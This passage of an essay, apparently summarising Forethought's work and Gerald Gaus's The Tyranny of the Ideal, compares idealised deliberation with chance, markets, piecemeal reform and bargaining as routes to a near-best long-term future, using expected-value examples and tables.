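Suppose an idealised process would reach a future worth 0.2 on the scale where a best feasible future is worth 1. That low score is no reason to avoid the process if every alternative would reach 0.1. Using the percentile benchmark also means comparing the process with its alternatives, because the benchmark includes only better futures that come about fairly often. Those futures could come from luckier runs of the process itself, or from chance, competition, piecemeal improvement or bargaining.

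| Way of choosing | What it selects for | What reveals a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised process | The best future by the right values | Reflection and trials |
| Chance | Nothing | Nothing |
| Competition and markets | Whatever spreads or sells | Defeat, extinction or bankruptcy |
| Piecemeal improvement | Anything better than the present | A reform that makes things worse |
| Bargaining | Whatever each group will accept | A group that refuses the deal |

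### Chance and by-products

Suppose one society picks a future at random, and an idealised process picks the best of *K* futures drawn in the same way. The society does better with probability 1/(*K* + 1), because all *K* + 1 draws are equally likely to be the best, whatever the distribution of value. Bad judgement could make the process no better than chance, but the process would do worse than chance only if its errors favoured bad futures.

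Many societies choosing at random would be a stronger rival to the idealised process than one would. If a billion groups each chose a future at random, and the values of those futures followed an exponential distribution, the best choice would be worth about 21 times the average. But the civilisation as a whole would still get only the average unless the other groups noticed the best choice and copied it.

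A great future might also be a by-product of people pursuing other things. Forethought imagines a ship whose crew don't care about reaching the island but do their jobs because they are paid only if they do. Similarly, people trading for their own benefit have made the world far richer than it was a few centuries ago, though hardly anyone has ever worked to make the whole world rich.

Self-interest would produce a mostly-great future only if what is good for each person very closely matched what is good overall. According to Forethought, the two might match if the value of the future is the total of everyone's wellbeing, and if goodness is a property of experiences that people can detect by having them. Anyone who had one of the best experiences would then tend to recognise it, so people looking for good experiences for themselves might discover the best ones and fill the future with them.

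Forethought thinks both views have some merit but doubts that they are enough, even together. The best experiences might require a mind so alien that no human could turn into it and remain the same person, and nobody would create such a mind out of self-interest. Selfish people would also have little reason to create extra happy lives, and might create digital servants whose lives were bad.

Some things that people produce for other purposes, such as knowledge and feats of engineering, may be good in themselves. But people will produce less of them than if they aimed for them directly, just as someone who buys books only to be well read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many as possible. Forethought concludes that by-products could make the future very good in absolute terms, but probably not mostly-great if the target is narrow. Its argument is even stronger for the hard-to-find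 futures in the search objection, because if people looking for an unfamiliar kind of mind can't find it, others will rarely come across it by accident.

### Competition and markets

Competition does better than chance at spreading what works. Firms that keep losing money close, and other firms copy the ones that succeed. But competition favours whatever is best at surviving and spreading, which may not be good. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that technologically advanced civilisations get much more of what they optimise for than of anything else, so a race to grab resources could lose most of the value of the future.

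Forethought considers one reason to expect a better outcome. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their wealth grows faster. If two groups start with equal wealth, and it grows by 2% a year for the patient group and 1% for the other, the patient group will be about 19,000 times as rich after a thousand years. If altruists are usually patient, they could end up owning nearly everything. But a patient egoist or fanatic would grow just as rich, and the important decisions may come long before then.

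A commenter on MacAskill's viatopia essay suggested that markets might be the best route to a good future. Governments would stop any one superintelligence from dominating and would tax people for the harm they do to others. Markets would decide everything else, and nobody would have to define the best future in advance. The commenter cited the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics as showing that markets maximise social welfare if nothing interferes with them.

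Another commenter replied that the theorems show something weaker. The first theorem shows that a competitive market without failures reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. An outcome that is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion can meet this condition. The second theorem, which needs further assumptions, shows that markets can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. A good outcome may then be due mostly to the redistribution. The first commenter agreed that redistribution was essential, and defended only the hypothesis that markets, taxes and transfers together might be enough.

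Both theorems take as given which people exist, what they want and what they know how to make, so neither addresses how to search for better futures. A market can be perfectly efficient even if nobody in it has ever thought of the best kind of mind. The proposed taxes also require someone to judge how bad each harm is, including harms to digital minds.

A better argument for using markets to search is that thousands of firms can try different ideas at once, and losses eliminate the bad ones. This works well when buyers can judge a product and benefit from it themselves. But the main beneficiary of a new kind of mind might be the mind itself, which can't pay anyone to create it. The commenter who favoured markets also proposed keeping many types of civilisation and arranging their competition so that those with higher welfare spread faster. That might work, but whoever arranged the competition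 would have to know how to measure welfare, which requires much of the judgement that an idealised process needs.

### Climbing without a map

People can also improve society one reform at a time, keeping the changes that work and reversing the ones that don't. The economist Amartya Sen argues that we don't need a picture of a perfectly just society to do this, just as we don't need to know about Everest to compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. The philosopher John Simmons replies that people who only make changes that are immediate improvements may get stuck at a point where no single reform helps, even though a better society is possible.

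The political philosopher Gerald Gaus took up this dispute in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He imagines a landscape of possible societies, where height represents how just a society is and societies with similar institutions are close together. *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (Wiens 2017) explains how the answer depends on how rugged the landscape is. If there is a single smooth peak, Sen is right, and climbing is enough. If neighbouring societies are no more alike in justice than distant ones, as in the most rugged version of the NK model, moving closer to the ideal is almost no evidence of progress. People need an ideal to guide them only if the landscape is moderately rugged.

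In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) gives an example with four areas of decision: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. Markets, bureaucracies or democratic votes could run each area, so there are 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 possible societies. At present, a bureaucracy runs public goods and markets run everything else. A democratic socialist scores this society at 50 for justice. Their ideal, which scores 100, would leave private goods to markets and decide the other three areas by vote.

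Putting public goods to a vote would bring society closer to the ideal, but rich people might control the vote, and the score would fall to 40. Putting a bureaucracy in charge of incomes would raise the score to 60, but the socialist sees this as a move away from self-government and so away from the ideal. Gaus calls this sort of dilemma "The Choice", in which people can either have a fairly certain improvement nearby or give it up to pursue a distant ideal they know much less about.

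Gaus thinks The Choice is almost certain to arise when a society has many institutions that affect one another. People can predict the effects of a small reform fairly well because they have experience of societies like their own. They may have no useful probabilities for a very different society. As they approach what they took to be the ideal, they will learn more about it and may decide that the ideal is somewhere else. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, sums up Gaus's advice as climbing whatever mountain you are on, since you probably can't see the highest one.

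If the socialist had a probability *p* of reaching the ideal, and failure would leave society at 40, the expected score from trying would be 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*). This is more than 60 only if *p* is greater than a third. A sympathetic essay from the Niskanen Center warns that anyone who gives up clear gains for an ideal should be very certain of it, and is probably wrong.

But how certain they need to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose society can either raise the value of its future from 0.01 to 0.02 for certain or gamble on a best feasible future, which has a value of 1. If the gamble fails, the value stays at 0.01. The gamble has a higher expected value if its chance of success is just over 1%. If value is fat-tailed, pursuing the distant ideal may therefore be the better choice in Gaus's dilemma, although people would still need some basis for thinking that their chance was 1% and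 not one in a billion.

Gaus leaves room for large steps as well as small ones. He describes a manufacturer that has most of its research teams make slight changes to an existing product and a few work on radical alternatives whose prospects nobody can judge. An idealised process could do the same. It could also set up small societies very different from today's, and so gain reliable knowledge of more than one part of the landscape.

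Piecemeal reform has one advantage over long reflection: people check each step against the world before taking the next. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* observes that any step in a chain of reasoning might be mistaken. If each step is 99% likely to be right, a hundred unchecked steps have only a 37% chance of all being right.

### Searching from different perspectives

Gaus's main remedy for getting stuck is diversity. He points out that somebody else might see bureaucratic control of incomes as a step towards the same democratic ideal, and that person would not face The Choice. He gives this example while discussing a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which people with different perspectives see different options as close to the present one, so a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck.

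In the earlier example with 16 yes-or-no choices, someone who changed one choice at a time could get stuck at 295 of the 65,536 combinations without reaching the best. If a second person could get stuck at just as many, but in unrelated places, the two would share only about 1.3 of these sticking points on average. With a third such person, the average number shared by all three would be about 0.006.

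Real perspectives overlap much more than this. The calculation also assumes that people can recognise a better option when someone else proposes it, but Gaus doubts that they always can. A proposal that is a small change for one person may be a large one for another, who can't predict how it would turn out. People with very different perspectives also tend to have different standards of justice. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) says that diverse societies may see more possibilities but disagree about what to look for.

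Gaus answers that ideas can travel through intermediaries. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may dismiss everything the other says. But the evangelical might talk to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. Each of them could eventually learn something from the others.

For this reason, Gaus rejects separate communities of like-minded people, like those he finds in Nozick's meta-utopia. Their members would lose contact with the people most able to show them what they had missed. In what he calls the Open Society, people belong to many overlapping networks. A professor may hold her colleagues, but not her pastor, to strict standards of evidence. Students in the 1960s could try out new rules about sex while they still shared most other rules with everyone else. They could not try out new property rules in the same way, because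 people who interact constantly need a single set of them.

Gaus concludes that people who want to know what perfect justice is have strong reasons to live among others who get it wrong. The society most likely to discover the ideal could therefore never collectively pursue any one ideal.

Wiens objects that Gaus's model takes each society's score for justice as given, so it shows how people might find an ideal but not how they could justify calling a particular society ideal. He thinks this hides how much the Open Society resembles the ideals that Gaus rejects, and that, like them, it could hinder progress towards greater justice. Gaus replies that, on Wiens's account, choosing the best option from any list would count as having an ideal, which makes ideals too easy to find.

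Other critics doubt that The Choice is so hard to avoid. Societies can often make local improvements while pursuing larger goals, and fighting local injustices may give people a clearer idea of full justice.

Gaus's remedy also works least well on the most rugged landscapes, where people need it most. There, a society may have to change several institutions at once to escape a minor peak, which makes the results harder to predict. With 20 institutions, there are 190 possible pairs to change, but 4,845 possible groups of four. An idealised process would have time to study them all, whereas an open society might never try the right one.

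### The island and the ship

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader named Rafael put a challenge like Gaus's to Moorhouse. Rafael accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target, but preferred to picture society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, with no island to reach. He read Forethought's analysis as implying that people who aim for a near-best future will probably miss it. He suggested improving the ship instead, and heading for waters that are very good, fairly easy to reach and hard to drift out of.

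Moorhouse agreed that the island analogy can mislead, because life on the ship matters too, futures may not divide neatly into successes and failures, and the value of the voyage may depend on its route. He then distinguished two worries. One was that the plan most likely to produce a great future might have a lower expected value than a more modest plan. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of a best feasible future and otherwise ends in extinction, while another guarantees a future worth 0.3. Only the first plan could produce a mostly-great future, but its expected value is 0.1.

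Moorhouse thought this worry was somewhat plausible. His own example of such a gamble was centralising power and hoping that whoever held it would choose well. He defended aiming at great futures only as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value.

The other worry was that the plan with the highest expected value might be unlikely to succeed, which seems fanatical. Moorhouse was also sympathetic to this, and said the essays don't claim that maximising expected value is always right. He hoped that in practice, aiming for a great future and improving the default one would call for similar actions. For example, concentrating power looks bad for both.

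Rafael responded by recommending Gaus's account of The Choice, which describes situations where Moorhouse's hope would fail. The hope is most reasonable for reversible decisions, since a good reform then does little to rule out a better one later. It's less reasonable for a large, fairly certain improvement that can't be undone, such as filling a galaxy with happy people.

### Bargaining between ideals

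People don't have to agree on an ideal if they can trade. In Forethought's favoured route to a mostly-great future, the minority who hold the correct moral view might start with as little as a millionth of all power. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who buys most of the known Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait because he wants them more than their owners do.

Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, for which the Milky Way is more than enough, and a minority of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

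Trade achieves much less when everyone wants as many resources as possible. Groups with different goals can sometimes share resources, for instance by creating beings who are both very happy and very wise. But people who want to fill the universe with the worship of different gods have little to offer each other, and each group may end up with only the resources it started with.

Forethought makes a rough guess that if one person in a thousand has the right altruistic values, such people will make up about one in a hundred of those whose desire for resources has no limit. If they controlled a hundredth of all resources, and everyone else's use of the rest was nearly worthless, the future would be worth about 0.01 on a linear view.

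Threats could destroy the gains from trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose bad things count a hundred times as much as good things made with the same resources. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm would slightly outweigh all the good that the other 99% could do. The table gives Forethought's assessment of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

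| Correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total goods minus bads; bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Limit on total goods minus bads; bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Separate limit on goods | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit | Uncertain at best | Unlikely unless groups can share |

Trade has other weaknesses. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the correct view. A majority might also ban the things that a minority values most.

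Trade also doesn't remove the need to search for the best futures. If the minority with the correct view controlled every galaxy but one and had never thought of the best kind of mind, they would miss it, just as an idealised process might. But trade keeps several groups searching at once, so one group's failure to think of something need not affect every galaxy.

### Could an idealised process borrow a better method?

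The people running an idealised process could use methods other than deliberation. They could try options at random, set up markets, reform one institution at a time or let groups trade, if any of these found better futures than deliberation did. The search objection would then be a criticism of how some idealised processes are designed, not a reason to do without one.

People in an idealised process would have to know that another method was better to have a reason to adopt it. Suppose unplanned competition would find better futures than reflection, but nobody could discover this in advance. The idealised process would then find worse futures than competition, but nobody choosing between the two would have had a reason to prefer competition.

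They might also reject a better method because it was cruel. Natural selection produced wings, but countless animals died young along the way. If the harm outweighed the value of what the method found, the method would not be better. If it didn't, people might still refuse on principle to cause it. They would then miss a better future because they objected to the method, not because they were unable to find that future.

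The reply is weaker if the better method works only when nobody is in charge. A firm that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to avoid losses. The economist János Kornai thought this was a serious weakness of state-owned firms in socialist economies. If an idealised process set up a market but could overrule the results, firms might spend their time trying to influence the process instead of looking for better products.

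The same problem arises for Gaus's Open Society, which depends on no group being able to impose its own ideal. Gaus warns that people who browbeat others into following their idea of justice undermine the conditions for discovering anything more just. The people running an idealised process would be tempted to do this, especially if they were sure their values were right.

The people deliberating could try to give up their power to interfere later. Suppose deliberation alone would reach a future worth 50 units, and an open society would reach 100 if nobody could interfere with it but only 60 if somebody could. If the people deliberating could not give up control, they would reach 60. If their last decision was to set up the open society under rules they had no power to change, they would reach 100.

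But then it could not step in if things went wrong. If the open society had a 50% chance of falling to a conqueror and ending up worthless, its expected value would be only 50, and the supervised version would be better. In that case, nobody could reliably get the full 100 units, with or without an idealised process.

Some methods of choosing may work only if nobody has ever been in charge. The founders of an open society choose its first rules and members, and could leave out the one perspective that would have led to the best future. Giving up control later would not bring that perspective back. But unplanned societies also leave people out, through conquest, poverty and accident. To defeat the reply, a supporter of the search objection would have to show that unplanned societies usually end up with a better range of perspectives than careful founders would choose.
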